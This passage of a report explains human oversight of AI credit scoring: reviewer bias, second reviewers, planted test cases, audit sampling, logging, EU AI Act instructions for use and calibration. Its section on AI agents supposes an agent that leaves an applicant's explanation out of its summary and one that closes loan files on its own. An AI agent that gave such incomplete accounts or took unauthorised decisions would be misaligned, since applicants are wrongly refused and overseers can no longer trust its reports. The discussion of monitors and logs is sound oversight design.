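Hiding the score until the officer has formed a view has a plausible psychological basis. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high risk score acts as an anchor, drawing a reviewer's attention to the facts that fit it. They cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, though people then accepted the system less readily. The EDPS notes that in some AI-assisted radiology, clinicians are encouraged to form their own judgement first. This evidence does not show that hiding the score improves lending decisions.

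It also seems to conflict with the car loan experiment described earlier, which suggested that a reviewer should start from the algorithm's estimate and not from a personal impression, but the two ideas are compatible if the officer's first note is about facts and doubts. Before seeing the 18%, an officer could usefully write "Ask what happened", but not "I'd say 5%", because few officers can estimate default rates well and the guess would anchor their later judgement.

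Of these measures, Article 14 requires only a second reviewer, and only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

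How much a second reviewer helps depends on how the organisation combines the two opinions. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and an officer reverses half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose two such officers review the same refusals without seeing each other's decisions, and their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals left standing | Loans wrongly approved | Total errors |
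|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| One officer | 40 | 46 | 86 |
| Two officers, either can approve | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Two officers, both must agree to approve | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Two officers, a third decides when they disagree | 40 | 7 | 47 |

The tie-breaker nearly halves the number of errors compared with one officer. The reduction comes from fewer mistaken approvals, as the tie-breaker catches no more wrong refusals than one officer would. A bank that cared most about wrongly refused applicants might prefer to let either officer approve, even though that leads to more errors in total. The tie-breaker also more than doubles the work, because two people read every file and a third person reads about 127 of them.

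The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two officers make mistakes independently. If the same misleading score leads both to the wrong decision in the same cases, the second officer adds nothing and the total returns to 86. The EDPS distinguishes review in parallel, where neither person knows the other's decision, from review in sequence, where one checks the other's work. Parallel review protects independence better, but review in sequence lets the second person examine the first one's reasons, which may suit a slow and complicated case.

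Planted test cases come from airport security, where software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS credits the technique with keeping screeners alert, but gives no figures. The benefit in training is better documented. Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training were less prone to automation bias or better at spotting errors later. However, Sterz and colleagues also note that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies.

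Planting errors also makes them more common, and attention drifts partly because errors are rare. At the earlier rate of one findable error in 200 files, an officer who reads 30 files a day would see errors almost eight times as often if the bank planted one a day. The planted files must contain the sort of mistake the system makes, and they must never lead to a letter to a real applicant. The EDPS accepts such tests only where they harm neither the reviewers' performance nor the people whose cases they handle. The ICO also suggests giving deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, presumably to see whether they change their mind.

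Rotation has the least evidence behind it. The EDPS recommends moving operators between tasks so that they do not slip into habit, but cites no research. The idea is reasonable, but it can leave operators with less experience in each task, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did. A bank could keep its officers' experience by rotating them between types of loan instead of moving them to another department every year.

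### Measuring the reviewers

A bank can learn most of what it needs to know about its reviewers from three numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs they change. In the example of 1,000 refusals, these rates are 50% and 5%. The third is how often two reviewers disagree about the same file.

The first two require knowing which outputs were wrong, and the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Planted cases solve this problem for the errors they contain. For real files, a panel of senior officers can decide a sample again without seeing the original result. Repayment data help with one group, the applicants whom officers approved against the system's advice. If 20% of them default, these overrides lose the bank money on average.

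A small test gives only a rough estimate of an officer's detection rate. An officer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That range is too wide to rank officers or set their pay, but pooling ten officers' results would narrow it to roughly 43% to 57% for the team.

Agreement between reviewers can mislead in another way, because much of it can arise by chance. The two officers in the table agree on about 873 of the 1,000 files. But each confirms about 914 refusals, so they would agree on about 843 files even if they chose their reversals at random. Their judgement accounts for only about 30 files above that level. The bank should therefore compare agreement with the level expected by chance, and look mainly at the files where at least one officer wanted to reverse the refusal.

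The EDPS lists error detection and override frequency as possible performance indicators, and wants organisations to test periodically how reviewers decide without the system's help. The ICO expects a documented test plan with target accuracy rates, acceptable tolerances and a report to senior management. Override frequency is useful to monitor but dangerous as a target, because reviewers who are short of the target can override decisions arbitrarily to meet it.

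Regulators will have to decide how much of this to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A bank would prefer the simpler tests, because an inspector can confirm in a minute that an override button is easy to find, while learning whether officers press it in the right cases takes months of test files.

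### What a sample misses

Most organisations will audit their reviewers by sampling. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example, and asks for the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling checks the reviewers' work, usually after the decisions have taken effect, and does not replace reviewing each case.

Random samples are good at finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If 80 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, a 10% sample will contain about eight of them. Suppose instead that only three are wrong, all among 30 applicants who recently moved from another country and whose short local credit records the system treats as bad. The sample then has about a 73% chance of missing all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the auditor recognises only half of the wrong decisions they read, the chance that all three go unnoticed rises to about 86%.

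To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three, the bank would have to sample about 63% of all refusals. It would do much better to read all 30 files from the small group, which adds only about 27 to the random sample. It is hard to know which groups to look at, though. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Complaints and officers' notes can suggest other groups to check.

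Sampling will probably catch a persistent fault eventually. If three such refusals occur every month, a 10% sample has about a 15% chance of missing all of them over six months. By then, though, the bank has wrongly refused 18 people, and its auditors have probably seen only one or two of the files, which might look like isolated mistakes.

### Checking the overseers

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes people who can influence the initial decision, such as loan officers, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors who read the logs. People in either group may be careless or incompetent, or have an incentive to ignore problems.

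His answer borrows from democratic theory. Elections and courts exist because officials may fail or abuse their power, and citizens can trust a government more when it has such checks. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust and proposes six principles for applying it to AI. In the bank, they might mean the following:

- Justification: the bank writes down why it uses the scoring system and what it expects from it.
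- Periodical mandates: the head of the audit team changes every few years, before becoming too close to the lending department.
- Collective decisions: several people decide whether the system is fit for use.
- Limited competence of institutions: the team that audits refusals does not also set lending targets.
- Justiciability and accountability: applicants can challenge the bank in court.
- Transparency: the bank publishes how its reviewers performed in tests, and says whether they rely on AI themselves.

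Laux wrote about a draft of the AI Act and mainly had public institutions in mind, although he thinks the principles can be relevant to companies. A bank doesn't answer to voters, and its audit team ultimately answers to the same board as its lending department. That makes outside checks by courts and regulators more important. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. It wants organisations to have a way to reopen decisions if a "rogue" reviewer got them wrong.

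The principles respond to the danger that human review can create unwarranted trust. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more after hearing that a human was in the loop. If the bank's reviewer is ineffective, applicants trust the system more but are no better protected. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* similarly treats some distrust as socially useful when proper oversight channels it.

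Distrust may make officers defensive, and an officer who expects punishment for a missed error has good reason to hide it. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an analysis of causes, such as too many alerts or unclear procedures, rather than a search for a scapegoat. The bank can distrust its officers without scapegoating them if it checks everyone routinely and treats most of what it finds as a fault in the process, but an officer who has just failed three planted cases may still feel blamed.

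### When an AI agent does the work

The system discussed so far produces a single score. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps, using tools such as email and databases. Suppose the bank uses an agent to prepare loan files. The agent reads the applicant's messages and payslips, asks the employer to confirm the job, updates the customer record, requests the credit score and drafts a reply.

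An officer who approves only the final letter may see a summary with the line "two missed payments, no explanation given", even though the applicant had explained in an email that the hospital stay was the reason. The agent left this out when it summarised the messages at an early step, and every later step relied on that summary. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, warns that one piece of invented or wrong information can spread through several stages of a decision in this way. Small error rates also add up. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 82% of files will be free of errors.

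The ICO gives examples of where a person can keep control. A user can let an agent make purchases up to a limit and require approval above it, or an organisation can make the agent ask before it opens certain personal information. The agent should also have access only to the data it needs, a rule that security specialists call least privilege. For the loan file, a sensible division might look like this:

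| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Read the application and payslips | No approval, but the agent can open only this applicant's file |
| Correct the income in the customer record | Automatic if it matches the payslip, with the old figure kept |
| Write to the employer | Approval, because the bank cannot take back what it reveals |
| Use the hospital letter | Approval, because it contains health data |
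| Refuse the loan or close the application | Full review by an officer, with the original messages |

If a bank's AI agent closes a loan application because a payslip is missing, the applicant does not get the loan, even though closing the file can look like routine administration. *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, a summary by the law firm Knights, explains that the ICO's draft test for solely automated decisions also covers agents. An agent that closes files on its own could meet that test even if nobody at the bank thought of it as making decisions.

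### What the logs should show

The ICO ran a call for evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that is not binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence. Several concern records: logs that show which agent did what and reveal any tampering, summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages.

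These are requests for evidence, so they do not yet settle what a log must contain. For each step in the loan file, a useful log would record the agent's identity, the permission it acted under, the data it read, changed or sent, and the recipient. For each approval, the log would record who approved and what was on their screen. An auditor could then find the step at which the hospital stay disappeared.

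The software that carries out the agent's actions should write the log, so that the bank does not rely on the agent's own account. A summary written by the agent is another output and can omit the email, just as the loan file did. Because the log contains a great deal of personal data, the bank also has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

### Who is responsible

An agent cannot be a controller. The ICO says agents are not legal entities, and that organisations remain responsible for the personal data they process even if they blame the agent for a mistake. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). According to Rijo, four British regulators, including those for competition and financial services, had already agreed in March that existing rules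 on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents.

Identifying the responsible organisation can be harder. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* explains that this depends on the practical realities of the processing, not necessarily on the contract. The bank is the controller when the agent prepares loan files for it. If the supplier also chooses to use applicants' messages to improve its own products, it is probably a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* says that organisations that decide the purposes and means of processing together are joint controllers and must set out who does what.

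The bank also needs to know what the supplier's agent does. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, says that organisations need evidence about data sources, purposes and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. It also says that they must show more understanding and oversight as automation increases. A bank could reasonably ask its supplier for sample logs before signing.

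Some applicants will use their own AI agents. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) points out that a person using such an agent oversees it without expert help. The ICO doubts that members of the public could set up or maintain controls without help, so it expects suppliers to put suitable systems and good governance in place before selling the agents.

### Too many approvals to read

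Asking a person to approve every step quickly fails as a safeguard. If the bank receives 300 applications a day and the agent takes 20 steps on each, officers face 6,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, that is almost 17 hours of work, and nobody can judge a disclosure of personal data in ten seconds. The officers would be able to intervene but wouldn't have enough time to work out when they should.

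In 20 hours, officers could instead spend two minutes on each of two important approvals per application, in addition to the full review of refusals. Fixed limits would cover the other steps, for example by blocking the agent from emailing anyone except the applicant without approval. These limits work as well at the end of a shift as at the start, but they stop only the problems that someone has foreseen.

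Another option is to use software to monitor the agents. The ICO says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and that they may need "supervisor agents". A supervisor agent could check every step and pass unusual ones to an officer. Its approval would not count as human involvement, because it is still an automated system, and the officer would depend on it to flag problems. The bank would have to test the supervisor agent with planted errors, as it tests its officers, and check a sample of the steps the supervisor let through.

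If testing shows that neither officers nor software reliably catch the agent's mistakes, the bank can still give the agent fewer tasks. For example, the agent could gather the documents, while the officer contacts the employer, changes the customer record and issues any refusal. The ICO notes that organisations without full control over an agent's behaviour still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

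## What should the instructions for use contain, and who should be able to read them?

Instructions for use should tell a reviewer what a score predicts, whom the provider tested it on, how often it is wrong and when to doubt it. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of new high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to supply instructions of this kind. Most of these providers must also upload them to a public database, which is not yet open. Publication would help applicants and their advisers, but the instructions do not show how a particular bank uses the system.

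### Why 18% means little on its own

The loan officer needs to know what period a score such as 18% covers. Suppose the bank lends for three years and accepts a risk of up to 12% over the whole loan. If a score of 10% covers all three years, it is within the limit. If it is the risk in each year, the risk over three years is about 27% (1 − 0.9³), and the bank should refuse.

The definition of default matters as much. If the system counts everyone who falls 30 days behind as a default, and half of them catch up and repay in full, an 18% score corresponds to a 9% risk of a real loss. A bank that read the score as an 18% risk of loss would refuse someone it should accept.

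A score also depends on the population the system learned from. Suppose 10% of the borrowers in the training data defaulted, but only 6% of this bank's borrowers do. If a missed payment is equally strong evidence of default in both groups, Bayes' rule lowers the 18% to about 11%, which is again below the limit.

The estimate itself is also uncertain. If the provider tested the system on 400 borrowers who scored about 18%, and 72 of them defaulted, the true rate for such people is probably between 14% and 22%, which is entirely above the 12% limit. If the test included only 60 such borrowers and 11 defaulted, the range is roughly 10% to 30%, and the test cannot show whether the true rate is above or below the limit.

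Finally, the officer needs error rates at the cutoff the bank uses. A brochure might describe the system as 92% accurate, but if 8% of borrowers default, a system that approves everybody is just as accurate.

### What Article 13 requires, item by item

Article 13 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 13*) places two duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand, but good instructions are not enough if nobody can interpret the system.

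The table lists the minimum contents and the question each item answers for the loan officer.

| Item in Article 13(3) | What the provider must state | The reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Who the provider is and how to reach it or its authorised representative | Whom do I call if the scores look wrong? |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Did the provider build this for personal loans? |
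| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in testing and in expected use, and what may affect them | How often is it wrong, and what makes it worse? |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | How could relying on the score harm the applicant? |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain an output | Can I see which facts raised the score? |
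| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific people or groups | Does it work for people like this applicant? |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, the input data it needs, or relevant facts about the training and test data | Is this file complete, and whose records did the system learn from? |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, how to interpret and use the output | What does 18% mean? |
| (c) | Changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system against the Act | Could the same file get a different score next month? |
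| (d) | The human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | What can I do if I disagree? |
| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Is this version still fit for use? |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Can I find out how the system produced last month's score? |

Several of the items an officer needs most have a qualifier such as "when appropriate". A provider can hardly argue that a percentage needs no guidance on interpretation, but it can more easily justify leaving out results by group, for example because it never collected the data. If the instructions don't include these results, a bank should ask whether the provider tested for differences and found none, or did not test.

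Item (b)(iv) only requires the provider to describe what the system can do to explain its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, connects the item with explainability techniques, such as software that shows how far the two missed payments raised the score. But if the system can do very little to explain its output, an accurate description of that would satisfy the item, though perhaps not the separate duty to make the system interpretable.

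The list leaves out the 12% limit because the provider does not choose it. It also doesn't cover where applicants' data go or how long they are kept.

### What the bank must do with the instructions

Under Article 26(1), the bank must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. If the provider built the system for personal loans, the bank could block staff from submitting mortgage applications to it. Just giving officers a manual would probably not be enough.

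Other parts of Article 26 also depend on the instructions. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An officer who enters income before tax where the system expects income after tax will make every applicant look safer. The bank must also monitor the system based on the instructions, although it can do this through the financial services rules described earlier. If the bank expects 90 defaults among 1,000 loans with scores near 9%, based on the instructions, and 150 borrowers default, it has good reason to contact the provider.

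Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(9), a deployer that the GDPR requires to carry out a data protection impact assessment must use the information provided in the instructions under Article 13. The assessment analyses the risks of the processing and the measures against them. Suppose the instructions report that the system overestimates the risk for people with short credit records. The bank's assessment should then estimate how many of its applicants have such records, describe what a wrong refusal could do to them and explain what the officers will do about it. The bank cannot just copy the provider's text, because the provider doesn't know the bank's limit, its customers or its officers' workload.

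### When these duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both articles. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. Both articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

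The bank's own system may be exempt even then. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sold the loan system in 2026 and does not change its design would never have to give the bank Article 13 instructions. The paragraph does not define a significant change, so providers and regulators may disagree about, for example, a yearly retraining on new loans. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, so a welfare office will eventually get instructions for an old system, while a bank may not.

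In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the exemption would give companies an incentive to release their riskier systems before the deadline. This is plausible for a product that is nearly finished, but less so for a credit model that the provider expects to redesign every few years, since a significant redesign would end the exemption.

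Providers that want to comply early have little official help with the format. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Commission has requested a standard on transparency and information for users, according to its *General FAQ*. By October 2026, however, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's updated overview, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 13 and 26.

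### What data protection law already asks for

The GDPR applies to the bank today, whatever the age of its system. The GDPR's accountability principle requires the controller to comply with the data protection principles and to be able to show that it does. A bank that cannot say what the 18% measures will struggle to show that it treats applicants fairly or keeps accurate data about them.

Article 25 of the GDPR also requires the controller to build safeguards into the processing from the planning stage, a duty known as data protection by design. Only Recital 78, in the preamble, addresses the provider. It encourages software producers to design their products so that controllers can meet their obligations. If the software company only delivers a program and handles no applicant data, the GDPR gives the bank no direct claim to good documentation. The bank has to demand it in the contract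 or buy from someone else.

In *AI, Large Language Models and Data Protection* (2024), Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises organisations to find out, before they use an AI system, what personal data the system uses and how, where the data go, whether the provider keeps or reuses them, and how the product lets the organisation meet its GDPR obligations. The product's documentation should answer these questions "in an understandable and accessible form". A bank could use them as a test when choosing a system to buy. The regulator also expects those who license an AI product to others to design it to facilitate data protection.

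This advice covers where data go, which Article 13(3) leaves out. It covers error rates in less detail, because the regulator was mainly writing about language models and the data that people type into them. A bank needs both kinds of information. Its officers should know whether the provider will keep a hospital letter that they paste into an AI tool, and what a score predicts when they read one.

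### A sample instruction sheet

Full instructions for a credit scoring system could run to dozens of pages, and no officer who handles 30 files a day will consult them for each one. The one-page sheet below would go on top of the full instructions. The system and all the figures are invented.

| Sample sheet: personal loan scoring, version 4.2 | Invented text and figures |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate the risk of default on personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000, for up to three years, to adults living in this country. |
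| Do not use for | Mortgages, business loans, job or rental applications, setting interest rates, or deciding which debts to collect first. |
| Meaning of 18% | Of 100 past borrowers with scores like this, about 18 fell at least 90 days behind before the loan ended. The other 82 did not. |
| Data used | Income after tax, time in present job, current debts and six years of credit records. The system has no information about why someone missed a payment. |
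| The 12% limit | The bank chose it, and the bank can change it. |
| Test | 20,000 loans from 2021 and 2022, all finished by December 2025. The test covers nobody whom lenders refused. |
| Distrust the score if | The applicant disputes an entry in the credit record, their income has changed in the last three months, or they have less than three years of credit records in this country. |
| Before refusing | Ask the applicant about any missed payments. |
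| Refer the case to a senior officer if | The score is between 10% and 14%, the applicant has short credit records, or you cannot reconcile the applicant's account with the file. |
| Record | The score and version number, what you checked, what the applicant told you, your decision, and one sentence of reasons whether or not you followed the score. Leave out medical details that you do not need. |
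| If several files show the same fault | Stop using the system and call the risk team. |
| Where data go | The system runs on the bank's own computers. The provider receives no applicant data. |

The back of the sheet would show the test results by group, also invented:

| Group | Loans tested | Defaulted | Repaid loans that scored above 12% | Defaulted loans that scored 12% or less | Defaults among scores of 16% to 20% |
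|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed or retired, at least three years of local credit records | 16,000 | 7% | 10% | 40% | 72 of 400 (18%) |
| Self-employed, at least three years of local credit records | 3,000 | 10% | 18% | 45% | 23 of 120 (19%) |
| Anyone with shorter local records | 1,000 | 8% | 30% | 35% | 10 of 90 (11%) |

Not all of the repaid loans that scored above 12% are mistakes, since the bank knowingly refuses many people who would repay. The difference between the groups deserves more attention, because borrowers with short records who repaid were three times as likely to score above the limit as those in the first group who did. A single overall figure, about one in eight, would have hidden this.

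The applicant with the two missed payments has five years in the same job. If they also have at least three years of credit records, they belong in the first row, where the 18% estimate matches what happened to past borrowers. The officer will find no reason in the sheet to doubt the estimate as a description of that group, but will find that the system cannot have information about the hospital stay and that they should ask before refusing.

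If the applicant had instead moved to the country two years ago, the last row would apply. Of 90 past loans to borrowers in that row with similar scores, only 10 (11%) defaulted, which is below the limit. But with so few loans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The sheet therefore instructs officers to refer such cases rather than subtract seven points.

The test loans are several years old, which is hard to avoid because a provider that predicts default over a three-year loan has to wait three years to see whether it was right. A system that predicted default within 12 months could be tested on more recent loans, but the bank would learn less from its score about the risk of default over the whole loan.

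The software company could not write this sheet alone, because it knows the test results and the excluded uses, but the bank has to supply the limit, the referral rules and the records it wants. The sheet would draw on the Article 13 instructions, which the bank would have to turn into working rules for its officers. Experiments would be needed to find out whether officers then act on such a sheet.

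### Giving instructions to the bank and giving them to the public

Article 13 requires the provider to give the instructions for use to deployers, but not to the applicant; other parts of the Act cover publication. Under *Article 49*, providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. *Annex VIII* lists what a provider must enter, including the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a basic description of its data and operating logic, the member states where it is available, and the electronic instructions for use. *Article 71* requires this information to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

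For a new credit scoring system, then, the instructions that the bank receives should also be open to anyone. The exceptions concern other kinds of system:

| System | Where the provider registers it | Can the public read the instructions there? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Public part of the database | Yes |
| Listed systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Secure part, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities | No, and the provider does not submit them |
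| Critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply | National register | Not through the EU database |
| A system in a listed area that the provider has concluded is not high-risk | Public part, with a shorter entry | No |

The exception for police and border systems is the most troubling, because the people affected may lose their freedom or their right to stay. The database entry for such a system also omits the description of its data and logic. Someone flagged by a border system can therefore learn less about it from the database than a loan applicant can about a credit score.

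Providers that conclude their system is not high-risk must name the legal condition they rely on. They keep the full assessment in their own files, but national authorities can request it. A credit scoring company can't use this route, since the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

An applicant would still have trouble finding the right entry. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the trial website for the database, a deployer has to register its use only if it is a public body or acts on behalf of one. A welfare office, for example, must enter its name and summarise its impact assessments, and it may not use an Annex III system that the provider has failed to register. Other deployers, such as private banks, may register voluntarily under the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* reproduces, but a bank gains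 little by doing so. Article 26(11) will oblige the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but does not expressly require it to name the product.

The timetable is also confused. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the registration duty in Article 49, so on its face that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission will set up the database only in the second half of 2027. A provider could also argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. In practice, the applicant cannot look up the bank's system in December 2026, and may never be able to if it counts as an old system.

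### Other public records of AI systems

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments, as deployers, publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. A record describes the tool and its data, how staff use it, what training they need and how someone can appeal. Central departments have had to publish these records since 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The standard does not bind private companies such as banks.

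The AI research paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed short documents, called model cards, to accompany trained models. A card sets out the model's intended uses, the data and the test results, with the results broken down by characteristics such as age and gender and by combinations of them. In one of the paper's examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs had different results for older men than for other groups, and an average would have hidden this difference. Article 13 covers much of the same information, but a model card is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

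System cards are the long reports that AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models. They focus on what a model can do, how it might be misused and how it behaved in safety tests. A bank whose AI agent prepares loan files could learn from a system card how often the underlying model invents facts in general. It probably wouldn't learn how often the model leaves a hospital stay out of a summary of an applicant's emails, because that depends on the bank's prompts, tools and files.

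| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | What it offers the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for use | Provider | One high-risk system and its intended use | Meaning and limits of the score, if the applicant can identify the product |
| UK public-sector record | Public body | A tool as that body uses it | Nothing for a private loan, but useful for a benefit claim |
| Model card | Developer | A trained model and its tests | Test results by group, if the developer publishes them |
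| System card | AI laboratory | A general-purpose model, its abilities and its risks | Very little about a particular decision |

Of these, only the UK record starts from where the decision is made. The most useful publication for a loan applicant would combine it with the EU instructions. The provider would describe the score, and the bank would describe its limit, reviewers and complaints process.

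### Should the instructions be public?

The best argument for publishing the instructions is that applicants can then hold a bank to the provider's advice. Suppose the provider advises deployers, in its published instructions, to refer people with short credit records to a senior officer. If the bank takes less than a minute to refuse an applicant who moved to the country two years ago, the applicant can quote that advice. Once Article 26(1) applies, a bank that ignores the instructions could also be in breach of the Act.

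Few applicants will read technical instructions after a refusal, but advisers are more likely to. A debt advice charity that sees 40 refused clients with short credit records could notice the pattern, look up the test results and help all of them with the same letter. Researchers could collect the instructions for every registered credit scoring system and count how many report results by group. Banks could use the instructions to compare products before buying one.

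The usual objection is that people will game the system, but how serious this is depends on what the provider reveals. Learning that missed payments raise a score might lead people to pay on time, which is what lenders want. But if the instructions revealed that the system reads an applicant's bank balance only on the day they apply, people could borrow money for a day to look richer. Exact weights and thresholds make such tricks easier, but Article 13 does not expressly require them. The meaning of 18% and the error rates in the sample sheet would barely help a dishonest applicant.

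Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than when an applicant demands the detailed reasoning behind one decision, because a provider can describe its tests without disclosing its code or the weight of each input. Customers choosing between products need to know about weaknesses such as poor results for self-employed borrowers, even if a competitor might use those results in its advertising.

Security is the hardest of the three. If the system cannot recognise a certain type of forged payslip, the loan officer needs to know, but publishing that weakness would help forgers. Annex VIII keeps the instructions for policing and migration systems out of the database, but makes no similar exception for lending. Fraud detection tools are partly a separate matter because the Act does not count them as high-risk credit scoring, but a weakness in the scoring system itself would still belong in its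 instructions.

A provider in this position might write vague instructions and send the details to its customers privately. Publication would then leave an officer who has only the official document knowing less than before. The provider might also breach Article 13, which requires complete information. To address this, the Commission's guidelines could allow a confidential annex for specific security weaknesses, while keeping the purpose, the meaning of the output, the test results and the referral advice public.

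Without waiting for the database, a bank could name its scoring product in the refusal letter and put its own one-page sheet on its website. It could leave the 12% limit off the sheet if it fears that applicants will adjust their figures to fit.

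## Do instructions and explanations help users interpret outputs correctly?

Explanations shown with an AI system's output tend to make people follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Confidence scores and warnings about specific weaknesses sometimes help people tell good outputs from bad ones, and practice with immediate feedback can help a great deal. Researchers have hardly tested instructions for use directly. Audits of published documentation suggest that much of it leaves out limitations users need to know.

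### Documents, training and cues

A loan officer can learn what an 18% score means from a document, from training, or from an on-screen cue beside the score. Each works better for some misunderstandings than for others.

| Aid | Example at the bank | What it could correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document read in advance | The one-page instruction sheet | Taking 18% for the risk in one year when it covers the whole loan | The officer may have forgotten it when it matters |
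| Training | Practice on old loans with known results | Trusting the scores too much or too little in general | It may not prepare the officer for a new kind of error |
| Cue beside the output | A note that this applicant has short credit records | Relying on the score in a case where it is unreliable | The officer stops noticing a cue that is always there |

The EDPS recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, and suggests training on what a tool does well and badly. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and weakest for the rationale.

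### What a calibrated 18% means

The 18% score is calibrated if about 18 of every 100 applicants who receive it default. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual default rates at every level.

To check this, a provider can group finished loans by score and count the defaults in each group. Suppose it tests 10,000 loans. Of 6,000 with scores near 4%, 240 defaulted, and of 3,000 with scores near 10%, 300 did, so both default rates match the scores. But of the 1,000 loans with scores near 18%, only 100 defaulted, which is 10%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between scores and default rates, weighted by group size. Here it is only 0.8 percentage points, because the eight-point gap applies to just a tenth of the loans. Yet a bank with a 12% limit would refuse all 1,000 people in that group, even though the group's default rate was within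 the limit. The officer therefore needs to know how well calibrated the scores are near the limit.

Calibration is also not enough to make a system useful. If 8% of borrowers default, a system that gives everybody a score of 8% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish between applicants.

Officers can easily misread an 18% risk of default, even when it is well calibrated. The 18% is the system's result, and confidence in that result depends on other things, such as how many similar borrowers the provider tested. One officer may think the system is only 18% sure of its result and ignore it. Another may take the score to mean that the applicant will default, especially if the screen shows every score above 12% in red, and so have little reason to ask about the missed payments.

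Some systems show a prediction and its reliability separately. A skin-cancer tool in a 2026 experiment gave each image a melanoma score and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the system had learned from. One image could have a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11. A bank could describe reliability in words, such as "few past borrowers resemble this applicant", because a second percentage beside the 18% would probably confuse people more.

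### Reasons shown beside the output

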